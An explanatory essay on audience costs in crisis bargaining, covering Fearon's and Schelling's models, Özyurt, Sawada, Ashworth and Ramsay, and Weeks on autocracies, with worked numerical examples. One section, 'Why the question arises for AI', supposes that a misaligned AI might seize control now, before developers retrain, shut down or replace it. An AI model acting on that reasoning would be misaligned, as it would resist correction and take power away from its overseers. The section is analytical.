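# Audience costs: how public commitments and constituencies push leaders toward war, and whether an AI would face the same pressure

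## What is an audience cost, and why would a leader want one?

An audience cost is the extra penalty a leader suffers from an audience for making a public commitment and then backing down, compared with conceding without having made it. The audience can be voters, a party, a circle of generals or foreign governments. If a president announces that he will fight for an island and then lets a rival take it, the audience cost is the penalty for looking like a bluffer, not the loss of the island.

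The term comes from political science, where scholars use it to explain how governments convince each other that they are ready to fight. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a public contest in which backing down hurts a leader more the longer the confrontation lasts, and concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states. The claim prompted much research and considerable doubt. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, counted over 400 references to it in scholarly journals, but found hardly any evidence of the effect when they looked for it in crises since 1945.

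The usual explanation for why a leader would want to be open to such a penalty starts with the broader question of why wars happen at all.

### Why war is a puzzle

Because war destroys lives and wealth, both sides would have done better to agree beforehand to whatever terms it ends on. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that any account of war between rational states must therefore explain what stopped the two sides from finding a settlement they both preferred to war, as well as why a leader expected to gain by fighting.

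He illustrated the point with two people who can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. If they don't agree, they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), and neither should accept less. But every split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than a fight.

In the general case, states A and B divide something worth 1 to each of them. A would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cost A the amount *a* and B the amount *b*. War is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B, so both prefer peace at any division that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. Political scientists call this interval the bargaining range. Its width is *a* + *b*, the combined cost of the war, so a range exists whenever fighting costs anything. Because both costs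 are measured relative to the stakes, a state that cares little about the disputed territory has a high cost of war even if it would lose few soldiers. A state with a low cost has high resolve, meaning it is more willing to fight rather than concede.

The result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that leaders don't enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that the thing in dispute can be divided. The last assumption looks the weakest, since some things, such as a throne, are hard to divide. A quarrel over the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon replied that governments can usually add money or link other issues until a compromise exists. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Powell (2006), using the same kind of model, went further, arguing that disputes over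 indivisible things are really cases where the sides can't trust each other's promises. That leaves two standard reasons why rational states fail to settle within the bargaining range.

### Hidden resolve and promises that cannot be trusted

Hidden resolve is the reason that matters most for audience costs. Each government knows how much it would bear to get its way, but its rival can only guess. In the $100 example, suppose a fight would still cost A $20, but A does not know whether it would cost B $20 or only $5. If B's cost is high, B will settle for $30, which leaves $70 for A. If B's cost is low, B will fight unless it gets $45, which leaves $55 for A. A can safely demand $55, or demand $70 and risk a fight worth only $30 to it. The larger demand gives A more on average if A thinks the chance that B's cost is high is more than five in eight. So a rational A may knowingly run up to a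 three-in-eight risk of a war that neither side wants. Fearon proved more generally that if A cannot learn B's cost, and its own cost is not too large, its best demand under very broad conditions carries some chance of war.

The other reason arises even when nobody hides anything. A state that is growing stronger may be unable to credibly promise its rival that it will not use its strength later. Fearon used this problem to explain preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker relative to its rival later.

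In an invented example of his argument, A and B dispute a province that yields 1 unit of value a year, and both discount the future so that holding it forever is worth 10. B has a 70% chance of winning a war today, but A's growth will cut that to 20% from next year. War costs B 1 unit, and the winner keeps the province. If B fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1, or 6. If it waits, A can offer it at most this year's whole yield, worth 1. From next year, A will give B only what B could then get by fighting, which is 0.2 × 10 − 1, or 1 (0.9 at today's value). Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.9, so B attacks. Both would do better with a permanent split giving B 65%, because B would get 6.5 instead of 6 and A would get 3.5 instead of less than 3, but nobody can make A keep to that split once it is strong.

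Fearon thought preventive motives had been more common in history than the fear of being struck first. He cited the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Taylor's claim depends on how he judged motives, and other scholars would classify the same wars differently.

### Why a threat alone proves nothing

If wars start because A doesn't know what B would fight for, B can't prevent them just by telling A. Fearon showed that A learns nothing from such statements when bluffing carries no penalty. If A demanded less after hearing a fierce announcement, B would make one whether or not it meant to fight. A knows this, so it makes the same demand as before. This is less true if the two sides expect to meet again often enough in similar disputes, because a reputation for honesty is then worth protecting.

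Fearon's example is the July crisis of 1914. On 18 July the German foreign secretary, Jagow, wrote to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austria-Hungary threatening Serbia or taking military measures against it. The warning was accurate, but in Fearon's reading it had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia had a reason to sound fierce whether or not it would fight. On 26 July the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, was still describing British and French support for Russia as a possible bluff. He also avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, because asking would have revealed how firmly Germany stood behind Austria and made Germany look like the aggressor. Some historians believe that Germany wanted the war,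 in which case miscalculation explains less of it than Fearon's account suggests.

A signal carries information when a less resolved government would not want to send it, so it must have a cost. Fearon listed five common ways a government can attach one: build weapons, mobilise its army, sign an alliance, pay to keep soldiers abroad, or ensure that its leader will suffer politically at home if the announcement turns out to be false. A government has to pay for a new fleet whatever happens, but a leader avoids the domestic political cost if he keeps his word or the other side gives way.

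### Giving up the freedom to retreat

The economist Thomas Schelling had worked out the underlying tactic four decades earlier. He wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who sees this has to plan for a fight to the end. The best-known example, which Snyder and Borghard recall, comes from Schelling's later books. In a game of chicken, two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other, he can no longer swerve, and the other driver has to choose between losing and crashing.

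Schelling's most exact example is a house sale. A house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who would like to pay $16,000. Simply saying that he will pay no more than that won't persuade the seller. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him. His claim that he will go no higher is now true, and the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

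Schelling pointed out a flaw in the bet. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. The bet works better when whoever would collect the penalty is hard to reach or buy off, and better still when the buyer has bet with many people. A national public meets both conditions fairly well, since a foreign government cannot easily pay millions of voters to forgive their leader.

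Schelling saw politicians and union officials doing something similar. Before wage talks, union officers would convince their members that the firm could pay $2 an hour and that any negotiator who got much less was incompetent. The officers could then truthfully tell management that they would lose their posts if they accepted $1.60. Schelling wrote that national representatives, too, often make public statements before a negotiation to stir up public opinion that permits no concessions. The audience must learn both the opening demand and the final terms, or it can't punish a negotiator for backing down. The method can also fail when both sides use it at once. If two bargainers commit themselves by letter and the letters cross in the post, each is tied to a position that the other can no longer accept.

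### What counts as an audience cost

In his 1994 article, as quoted by Snyder and Borghard, Fearon distinguishes two kinds of cost to a leader who backs down. The first is the cost of conceding the issue itself, which is the same whether the leader gives way on the first day or after a month of escalation. The second is whatever the crisis adds, which includes its physical costs, the risk of accidental war, and audience costs, meaning the disapproval of foreign and domestic audiences who watched the leader threaten and then retreat.

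Suppose that giving up a border district without first making a threat would lower a prime minister's approval by 10 points, and that giving it up after a televised ultimatum would lower it by 25. The audience cost of the ultimatum is 15 points, because losing the district would have lowered approval by 10 anyway. Some writers use the term more broadly, for any public dissatisfaction with a leader who fails to defend the national honour. Snyder and Borghard use the narrow sense, which is the only one that isolates the effect of the threat.

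The prime minister wants to put those 15 points at risk because the other government can see the risk too. A leader who did not mean to fight would be reluctant to take it, so the ultimatum is evidence of resolve in a way that a private note is not. If the rival gives way, the prime minister loses none of the points. The same 15 points can also change what the prime minister prefers. Someone who would have conceded at a loss of 10 points may choose to fight rather than lose 25. This is lock-in, the point at which backing down is worse for a leader than fighting.

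For that reason many leaders want only a small audience cost, or none. Snyder and Borghard argue that leaders almost always try to keep their options open. They cite Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's study of twentieth-century crises, which found no threat that created a commitment the government making it did not already have. Governments usually warned of unspecified "grave consequences". The Eisenhower administration promised to answer aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing", which left it free to do very little. A vague threat gives an audience less to hold against the leader, but it also gives the opponent less information.

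### Three pressures that are easy to confuse

A leader may find it hard to back down because of what he has already said in public. He faces an audience cost in the strict sense if the same concession would have hurt him less had he kept quiet.

Punishment from a public that was already hawkish differs from an audience cost, because such a public dislikes the concession itself and would punish a leader who had made no threat about as much as one who had. Schelling observed that a person publicly challenged to a game of chicken who declines to play has already lost, and a government facing a hostile move can be in that position without having threatened anybody. The distinction is hard to draw in practice because hawkish publics demand threats. In the few crises where Snyder and Borghard found audience costs, the public already favoured a hard line and had often pressed the leader into making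 the threat. Leaders can also create this pressure themselves, as Schelling's union officers did when they stirred up the members who then limited what they could concede.

Either kind of disapproval can hurt a leader who fears losing office. This fear doesn't push every leader in the same direction, since voters who want peace can remove a leader for fighting, and a ruling clique can remove one for losing. Some audience costs don't depend on it, because a leader with a safe seat may still hate to be caught bluffing. But Fearon noted that domestic audience costs require a leader who holds power on someone else's behalf. A perfectly secure ruler has to make his threats believable by other means, such as an expensive mobilisation, limited fighting or his reputation abroad.

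### Why the question arises for AI

A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject, could face a choice much like that of the declining state. Its developers may retrain it, shut it down or replace it with a successor that does not share its goals, so its chance of getting what it wants by seizing control may be better now than later. The developers would also find it hard to promise believably that they will leave its goals some room once they have the upper hand. The analogy has limits, because a system that expects to gain influence by waiting is in the position of the rising state and has reason to be patient. Public commitments are one proposed driver of human wars, and an AI has no voters to hold it to its word. If such commitments account for many wars, the human record may overstate how readily an AI would attack, but if they account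 for few, their absence changes little. Human allies whom the system needs, or other running copies of the same model, might also take the voters' place.

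## How can a public threat make war more likely?

A public threat carries information because it is risky for the leader who makes it. The same risk can lead two governments into a war over something neither would have fought for when the dispute began. Fearon explained how in his 1994 model.

### A contest of endurance

In the model, two governments dispute a prize, and at every moment each can attack, back down, or escalate. Attacking starts a war, and backing down gives the prize to the rival. Escalating means continuing the confrontation a little longer in the hope that the other side gives way. A government that backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows each day the confrontation continues. Each government knows its own cost of war but knows only the range within which its rival's cost could fall.

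Fearon assumed that the cost of backing down grows during a crisis. Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, suggested that it grows because the longer a leader holds a hard line, the more people he convinces that he means it, and the more he loses by giving in.

In an invented example of the model, the prize is worth 100 to each side. Each side's cost of war, after counting whatever it might win by fighting, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 150. State A has an attentive public, so its audience cost rises by 2 a day, while State B's rises by 1. On the first day neither has any audience cost yet, so both would rather give up the prize than fight for it, whatever their cost of war.

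Each side still has a reason to wait, because the other might give up first. At the start, waiting one more day adds 2 to A's audience cost and might win it the prize, worth 100, so waiting is worthwhile only if B has at least about a 2% chance of yielding that day. B's audience cost rises half as fast, so B will wait if A has at least about a 1% chance of yielding. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its plan, each yields at the rate that keeps the other waiting. Özyurt's formula for that rate is *c* / (*v* + *ct*), where *v* is the value of the prize, *t* the number of days so far and *c* the daily rise in the *rival's* audience cost. B's rate starts at 2% a day and falls to 1% by day 50, while A's starts at 1% and falls to about 0.7%.

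The governments that back down are the less resolved ones, for which war would be worst. By day 50, A's audience cost has reached 100 and B's has reached 50. Any A with a cost of war above 100 has already backed down, and so has any B with a cost of war above 50. If neither side has backed down by then, both prefer war to backing down, so they fight.

The crisis lasts exactly 50 days because A's chance of having yielded by the end must equal the share of possible As for which war would cost more than 100. That share is one third, and A's daily rate of yielding reaches it in 50 days. Two thirds of possible Bs have a cost of war above 50, but B's daily rate would give it only a one-in-two chance of yielding in that time. B makes up the difference on the first day by giving up the prize without a contest in a third of all disputes. Of the crises that continue, B backs down in about 42% and A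 in about 24%, and the remaining third end in war.

Each side learns about the other as such a crisis goes on. At the start, A thinks there is a 50% chance that B will never yield. By day 25 it puts the chance at 75%, and by day 50 it is certain. But by then it may be too late for A to act on what it has learned. Suppose A would lose 90 by going to war. It would gladly have given up the prize on the first day if it had known B would never yield, but on day 50 it fights, because it would now lose 100 by retreating. B can become locked in the same way.

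### Who backs down

Fearon's main result is that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. In the example, A yields less often than B, although the two value the prize equally and face the same range of war costs. The audience costs affect these odds only through their ratio, so if both rose twice as fast, the crisis would end on day 25 but the odds would be the same. Fearon's claim about democracies rests on this result and on the assumption that their leaders face stronger audiences. He also expected a crisis between two democracies to need fewer steps of escalation.

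More surprisingly, military power and the importance of the stakes, where everyone can observe them, have no direct effect once a crisis has begun. Suppose that B has a visibly weaker army, so that its cost of war could be anything from 0 to 300. B then gives up on the first day in two thirds of disputes, up from one third. But in the crises that continue, the chances of A yielding, B yielding and war are the same as before. Both governments knew about B's army from the start, so a B that is likely to lose has usually given up already, and one that stays must be unusually willing to fight.

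Political scientists call this a selection effect. In a companion article, *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994), Fearon used it to revise the conventional view that a state's threats work better the more the balance of power or interests favours it. The states that enter crises are not a random sample of all states, so the balance measured before a crisis can be a poor guide to which state will back down.

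These results depend on strong simplifications. The model does not allow compromise, because one side must take the whole prize, fight for it or let it go. It also assumes, as a working hypothesis, that democratic and authoritarian audiences differ.

### When a stronger audience is a handicap

An attentive public can help a leader by making the leader less likely to yield, but Özyurt showed that this advantage depends on what the two sides are unsure about. He kept Fearon's rules but assumed that, for reasons unrelated to the crisis, some leaders never back down. For instance, politicians at home might refuse to ratify any retreat. The other leaders are flexible and bluff when they expect to gain from it.

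Let *z* be the chance that a leader is the stubborn type, *v* the value of the prize and *w* the cost of war. Özyurt proved that the side whose audience cost grows faster has the advantage only if *v*/*w* is greater than *z*/(1 − *z*). If leaders are very likely to be stubborn, or the cost of war is very high compared with the value of the prize, the other side has the advantage.

If the prize is again 100, audience costs again rise by 2 a day for A and 1 a day for B, and war costs either side 400, the ratio *v*/*w* is 0.25. If one leader in ten is stubborn, *z*/(1 − *z*) is about 0.11, which is below *v*/*w*, and A has the advantage because B gives up on the first day half the time. If four leaders in ten are stubborn, *z*/(1 − *z*) is about 0.67, which is above *v*/*w*, and B has the advantage. A then gives up on the first day 30% of the time, and B never does.

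This happens because B initially yields at twice A's daily rate, so a B that is still holding out soon looks stubborn. If four in ten leaders are stubborn, B can convince A by day 75 that it will never yield. A would need until day 150 to convince B, and its audience cost would not lock it in until day 200. If only one in ten is stubborn, B needs 450 days to convince A, and A's audience cost locks it in long before then.

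Özyurt found that a leader whose audience cost starts higher than the opponent's always gains if both costs then grow at the same rate. A leader whose cost only grows faster than the opponent's may lose. A leader who can stake a great deal in a single speech is therefore better placed than one whose embarrassment builds up gradually.

Özyurt thought this might explain why leaders use public threats selectively. The first President Bush explicitly threatened Saddam Hussein over Kuwait in 1990, but both he and Clinton kept their policies on Bosnia vague. Britain gave Iran only mild warnings in the Abadan crisis of 1951 but made serious threats against Argentina over the Falklands in 1982. These cases illustrate the idea without testing it, since Özyurt did not measure the stakes or the chance that a leader would be stubborn in any of them. Whether his model or Fearon's fits better depends on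 how often leaders refuse to retreat for reasons unrelated to how much a war would hurt them.

### Tying hands or paying at once

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) named the two kinds of costly signal. A leader sinks costs when he bears them at once, as when he builds a new fleet, and ties his hands when he will suffer only if he backs down. Moving troops sinks costs but also improves the chance of winning, so few real measures are purely one kind. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, NATO placed about 40,000 troops under its own command in the east of the alliance, and its secretary general called this a clear message to Moscow.

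In Fearon's model, leaders can signal resolve by tying their hands, which means making a public threat they would be punished at home for abandoning, or by sinking costs, such as the expense of mobilizing troops. They never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, but this also brings a greater risk of war than sinking costs does.

An invented example shows why. A defender holds a territory that a challenger wants, and conceding it is worth 0 to the defender. A defender with low resolve gets 10 if nobody attacks and −20 if it fights. A defender with high resolve gets 30 if nobody attacks and 10 if it fights. Without a public threat, a low-resolve defender would concede to an attacker and a high-resolve one would fight. The challenger can't tell which it faces and thinks the two equally likely. Three challengers in ten attack even when they are certain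 that the defender will fight. The other seven attack a defender that is certain to concede but not one that is certain to fight.

Suppose first that the defender can show its resolve only by spending money. A low-resolve defender that pays to look tough avoids an attack 70% of the time, which is worth 10, and concedes the other 30% of the time, which is worth 0. Its expected gain is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0, or 7, so if the signal costs 7, it has no reason to pay. A high-resolve defender does pay, because it gets 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 − 7, or 17. If it didn't, every challenger would assume it had low resolve and attack, and it would get only 10. War therefore happens only when a high-resolve defender (50% of cases) faces a challenger that nothing deters (30%), which is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%, of the time.

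Now suppose that the defender can make a public threat, and that it would lose 25 by backing down. If attacked after making the threat, a low-resolve defender fights, because it would lose 20 by fighting and 25 by retreating. It expects the threat to prevent an attack 70% of the time and lead to a fight the other 30%, so threatening is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or +1. That is better than the 0 it gets by conceding, so it makes the threat. The high-resolve defender also makes the threat, which is worth 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 10, or 24, to it. Both types threaten and then fight if attacked, so war occurs whenever the challenger can't be deterred, which is 30% of the time.

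The public threat doubles the risk of war, but the defender still prefers it because its average payoff is 12.5, compared with 8.5 under the sunk cost. The payoff is higher because no defender spends the 7. All of the extra wars involve low-resolve defenders that would otherwise have conceded. Both types of defender make the same threat, so the challenger learns nothing about the defender's original resolve. It doesn't need to, because the threat gives the low-resolve defender a reason to fight.

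Tying hands doesn't always raise the risk of war this much. If the low-resolve defender would lose 30 instead of 20 by fighting, it would back down when attacked, and its bluff would be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 25, or −0.5. Only high-resolve defenders would then make threats, and war would again occur 15% of the time. If every challenger could be deterred, a threat that committed both types of defender to fight would cause no war. The danger comes when a challenger attacks despite the threat and the defender fights because backing down has become worse for it than war.

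Whether the threat makes war more likely also depends on how many challengers would attack without any signal from the defender. A threat reduces the number of attacks, but each remaining attack leads to war. Without a signal, the challenger sees even odds that the defender will fight. If three quarters of challengers would attack at those odds, war occurs 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5%, of the time, which is more often than with the public threat. If fewer than 60% would attack, war is less likely without the threat.

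### Threats too weak to bind

Sawada and colleagues worked out these trade-offs in general and added the case where a leader cannot create a large audience cost. They proved that if a leader can create a large enough audience cost, tying hands (which they call burning bridges) always gives the defender a better average result than sinking costs (burning money). Tying hands leads to more war than sinking costs when the audience cost commits low-resolve defenders to fighting and some challengers cannot be deterred. The two lead to equal amounts of war when the audience cost only deters low-resolve defenders from bluffing.

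Now suppose the audience cost in the example is only 10. A low-resolve defender would retreat if attacked, since losing 10 is better than losing 20. If its threat still deterred seven challengers in ten, bluffing would be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10, or 4, so it would bluff. Challengers know this, so more of them attack. Some low-resolve defenders keep bluffing until half of all threats are met with an attack and a bluff is worth nothing (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10). High-resolve defenders also make threats, and half of them end up fighting challengers who hoped they were bluffing. Since half of defenders are high-resolve, war occurs 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, of the time. With an audience cost of 5, challengers attack after two threats in three and war occurs 33% of the time, more often than when the cost was large enough to keep every defender from backing down.

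Fearon's finding that leaders never bluff depends on leaders being able to make their audience costs as large as they like. Sawada and colleagues think small audience costs may be more realistic, because they see little evidence that the costs are usually large enough to commit a leader. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) tried to estimate the costs from real disputes, which is itself difficult.

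Being able to create slightly larger audience costs can even hurt the defender. When the cost is so small that every low-resolve defender bluffs, challengers learn nothing from the threat, and raising the cost a little only makes bluffers lose more when challengers expose them.

For governments in this position, Sawada and colleagues propose a third way to signal. Before a government knows how much it will care about a future dispute, it commits to a rule that sets which costly step it will take at each level of resolve. It remains free to fight or concede when the dispute arises. Because the rule prevents a low-resolve government from copying a high-resolve one, the step no longer has to be costly enough to discourage imitation. In the example, a cost of 1 would work as well as a cost of 7, and war would still occur only 15% of the time.

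| How the defender signals | Chance of war | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No signal (three quarters of challengers attack) | 37.5% | 8.75 |
| Sunk cost of 7 | 15% | 8.5 |
| Sunk cost of 1, fixed by a rule in advance | 15% | 11.5 |
| Audience cost of 10 | 25% | 10 |
| Audience cost of 25 | 30% | 12.5 |

If high resolve is more likely than low resolve, reversing the rule reduces the expected loss, because only the less common low-resolve government takes the damaging step and doing nothing signals strength.

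Sawada and colleagues suggest laws and automated systems as ways to make such a rule binding. The nearest existing model is DEFCON, the American scale of military alert levels, which ties preplanned, visible measures to the level of threat. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara warned that the Soviet Union would immediately notice any reduction in the alert and read it as a sign, but he also wanted the bombers to stand down soon because the alert was using up spare parts. The proposal works only if a government cannot quietly rewrite its rule once a crisis starts. Sawada and colleagues leave the case of imperfect commitment to future work.

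### When both leaders commit

In the cases so far, only one side has made a threat, and its rival could still choose how to respond. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2005), in *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining*, model negotiators who tell their constituents before talks begin what they will bring home. As in Schelling's wage talks, such an announcement strengthens a negotiator's bargaining position. But when both negotiators face similar political costs for going back on their word, they end up like Schelling's bargainers whose letters crossed, and both would do better if neither had made an announcement.

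Public threats can lead to war in the earlier $100 example, where each leader can have $50 by agreement and a fight is worth $30 to each. Suppose each leader can publicly announce that he will accept no less than $65, with an audience cost worth $40 if he takes less. If only one announces, he gets his $65, because the other prefers the remaining $35 to a fight. If both do, their demands total $130. Settling for $50 would leave each with $10 after the audience cost, less than the $30 from fighting, so they fight even though neither has misjudged the other's strength.

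Each leader would like to be the only one to announce. If they must decide at the same time, neither can be sure that the other will hold back. In the only equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each announces three times in four, and they go to war 56% of the time over money they could have split.

Tarar and Leventoğlu (2009), in *Public Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, found the same kind of result in a model of international crises. War becomes a possible equilibrium once both sides use public commitments for leverage. They took this as a reason for governments to negotiate in secret, because no audience can punish a leader for retreating from a private demand. They also offered an explanation for the common claim that a disputed territory cannot be divided. A leader may say so to win a large concession, and a compromise may still be possible afterward.

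### What audience costs cannot do

Liu (2021), in *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining*, showed that even a well-designed audience cost cannot eliminate the risk of war by making every leader reveal his true resolve so that the two sides can settle. He imagined a powerful mediator who wants to rule out war completely and asked when a settlement exists that every possible leader on both sides would accept.

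If the mediator has ruled out war, a leader can exaggerate his resolve without risking a fight. Every leader will therefore claim whatever brings the best deal, and the mediator has to give each side at least what its most resolved possible leader would expect to get from a war. Peace is certain only if the thing in dispute is valuable enough to satisfy the most resolved possible leaders of both sides at once. This condition does not depend on audience costs, whatever form they take.

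The condition holds in the $100 example where A did not know whether a fight would cost B $20 or $5. War is worth $30 to A and $45 to the tougher version of B, a total of $75, so a mediator could propose $55 for A and $45 for B, and neither version of B would refuse. If A could make the offer itself, it might still demand $70 and risk a war. The condition fails if the governments have private reasons to be confident of winning. If the most confident version of each expects a 70% chance of victory and a cost of $15, a fight is worth $55 to each, and $100 cannot satisfy them both.

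Under Liu's result, audience costs can still matter when some risk of war is acceptable. In that case, as in Fearon's model, they help distinguish resolved leaders from unresolved ones, because a leader who exaggerates may have to either fight or be punished by the audience for backing down.

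## Who can punish a leader for backing down, and why would they?

The models so far assume that an audience will punish a leader who retreats. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz asked in 1999 why it would, in a passage that Ashworth and Ramsay (2022) quote in *The accountability of politicians in international crises*. Anyone who has played poker knows that bluffing is sometimes a good strategy, so voters shouldn't object just because a rival has called their leader's bluff. They may even agree that retreating was better than fighting.

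### Why an audience would mind

One answer is that voters punish a broken threat because it reveals a poor leader. In the model in *International Crises and Domestic Politics* (Smith 1998), a leader's ability affects how a crisis turns out, so voters judge ability by results. A firm statement deters enemies and also impresses voters, so every leader has a reason to make one. But in equilibrium only the least competent leaders break their promises. Voters who see a broken promise can therefore infer that they have a bad leader, which gives them a reason to replace him even if they liked the retreat.

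Another possible reason to punish a leader for backing down is to restore the country's reputation. Guisinger and Smith (2002), in *Honest Threats*, argued that governments keep their word so that others will believe them in later crises. They compared two cases, one in which foreigners attach a record of honesty to the whole country and one in which they attach it to the individual leader. If the record belongs to the leader, citizens have an incentive to remove one who bluffed, because a successor does not inherit it. If it belongs to the country, replacing the leader does not restore trust. A public that cares about its reputation will therefore punish a bluff only if it expects the punishment to restore some trust.

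The evidence, mostly from experiments on Americans, leans towards the view that people punish leaders for backing down because it looks incompetent, rather than because it damages their country's reputation. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Nomikos, 2019) reports that Americans also disapproved of foreign leaders who backed down, even though a foreign leader's bluff does no harm to the reputation of the United States.

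### Punishment as a way to control leaders

Ashworth and Ramsay gave a third answer, in which voters punish retreat because the prospect of punishment changes how their own leader and the rival government behave. In their model, two countries, Home and Foreign, share a resource. Home's leader privately learns how likely Home is to win a war, then either accepts the existing division or starts a crisis by demanding more. Foreign responds with an offer, which the leader accepts or rejects by fighting. The leader wants to stay in office and feels only part of the harm a war would do to the citizens. The citizens see whether the leader accepted the existing division, settled or fought, but they can't judge the terms of a settlement. They decide in advance how likely they are to keep the leader in each case.

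In an invented example, the resource is worth 100 and Home starts with 50. Home's chance of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The leader feels half of Home's cost of war and values office as much as the whole resource. Several rules serve the citizens equally well, and these are two of them:

| Cost of war to each side | Chance of keeping office after staying out | After settling | After fighting |
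|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 60% | 55% |
| 30 | 80% | 40% | 45% |

When war costs 10, Home's leader starts a crisis if Home has at least a 60% chance of winning. Foreign offers 70, and the leader accepts unless Home's chance is above 80%. A leader who accepts has gained 20 for the country without fighting, and the citizens prefer this to what they had before. The rule still cuts his chance of staying in office from 80% to 60%.

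The penalty for settling deters leaders with poor chances of winning, who would otherwise start crises too, to collect the 70 that Foreign offers. Foreign would expect this and offer less. If the citizens removed the penalty but still left fighting 5 points worse than settling, Foreign would offer only 50. War would then occur 40% of the time instead of 20%, and the citizens would average 58 instead of 60.

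When war costs 30, the rule departs further from what the citizens want. Foreign now offers 90, while even certain victory would be worth only 70 to Home's citizens. They would much rather settle than fight, yet they punish their leader more for settling than for fighting. This makes the leader willing to hold out for 90, and since Foreign offers it, there is no war. These citizens are doves by Ashworth and Ramsay's definition, because they would rather keep the existing division than have their leader start a crisis.

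Ashworth and Ramsay proved that the citizens' best rule always punishes settling more than staying out. It punishes settling more than fighting only when 2*gh* + *f* is greater than 1 − *y*, where *y* is Home's original share, *h* and *f* are the costs of war to Home and Foreign, and *g* is the fraction of Home's cost that the leader feels. The extra punishment for settling rather than staying out is an audience cost in the strict sense, but lock-in depends on how the rule treats settling compared with fighting. In the first row of the table, the leader pays an audience cost of 20 points for settling, but the rule still gives him less reason to fight than to settle.

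The rule's weakness is that citizens must still follow it after it has served its purpose. In the model, they lose nothing by removing a leader who won a good deal, because any replacement is just as able. Real voters might forgive him, and a rival state that expected this would offer less. Ashworth and Ramsay present the rule mainly as a benchmark for how rational voters would behave.

They also considered citizens who can judge the terms of a settlement and threaten to remove a leader who accepts less than a certain amount. The foreign state then offers that amount, so the citizens never have to carry out their threat. Finding few leaders who lost office after backing down is therefore weak evidence against audience costs.

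### Audiences without elections

Fearon's examples of audiences included kings, rival ministers and politburos, but he expected democratic leaders to face stronger audiences. Weeks (2008) argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* that this underestimates how many dictators depend on party officials, army officers or relatives who can remove them. In her account, a leader can generate audience costs if a domestic group can and will coordinate to punish him, if the group thinks worse of a retreat after a threat than of conceding without one, and if foreigners can see that it might act. She saw no reason why elites in autocracies would mind a retreat less than voters do, so regimes should differ mainly in whether such a group would coordinate and whether foreigners could see that it might act.

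Weeks compared coordination among officials against a dictator to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a rabbit alone. An official who moves against the dictator may gain a better post if enough colleagues join him, but he may go to prison if they don't. He needs to know what they think, and they won't tell him if the leader's agents are listening. Whether officials can coordinate therefore depends on who controls the secret police. Nikita Khrushchev did not control the KGB, and the officials who removed him as Soviet leader in 1964 secured its cooperation before they acted.

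To punish a leader, officials must also expect to keep their own positions after he falls. Nearly all of Khrushchev's senior colleagues kept theirs. In Argentina, members of the military junta removed three of their own leaders between 1976 and 1983. Kim Il Sung of North Korea, by contrast, once purged 17 of his Politburo's 26 members and gave high offices to his relatives. Officials who owe their careers to one man have reason to keep him in power even after he has embarrassed the country.

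Foreign governments can see that a leader risks punishment for backing down if they know that a politburo could remove the leader. They don't need to know what it thinks about a particular dispute. *The Times* of London, for example, reported on Khrushchev's political difficulties both before and after the Cuban missile crisis. The risk is harder to judge in a new regime, because outsiders can't yet tell whether anyone will follow the official rules.

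Weeks therefore expected audience costs in stable democracies, single-party states, military regimes, dynastic monarchies (where the ruling family can replace the king) and a mixed group of other stable autocracies. She expected lower audience costs in personalist dictatorships, where one man controls appointments and the security services, in monarchies where the king rules without his family, and in regimes less than about three years old.

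She tested this on 1,582 disputes between 1946 and 1999 in which one state threatened or used force against another. If a threat is believable, the target should be less likely to respond with military action. Democracies met less resistance than autocracies as a group, as earlier studies had found, but most of the difference disappeared when she separated autocracies by type. The table gives her estimates for a typical dispute over policy, adjusted for military power, distance, alliances and other factors.

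| Regime making the challenge | Predicted chance that the target resists |
|---|---|
| Stable democracy, single-party state, dynastic monarchy or mixed autocracy | about 27% each |
| Military regime | about 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist dictatorship | 48% |

Personalist dictatorships and recently changed autocracies differed clearly from stable democracies. The evidence that new democracies differed was weaker, and the estimate for military regimes was too imprecise to show whether they differed from democracies. A regime's overall level of autocracy did not explain the differences among autocracies.

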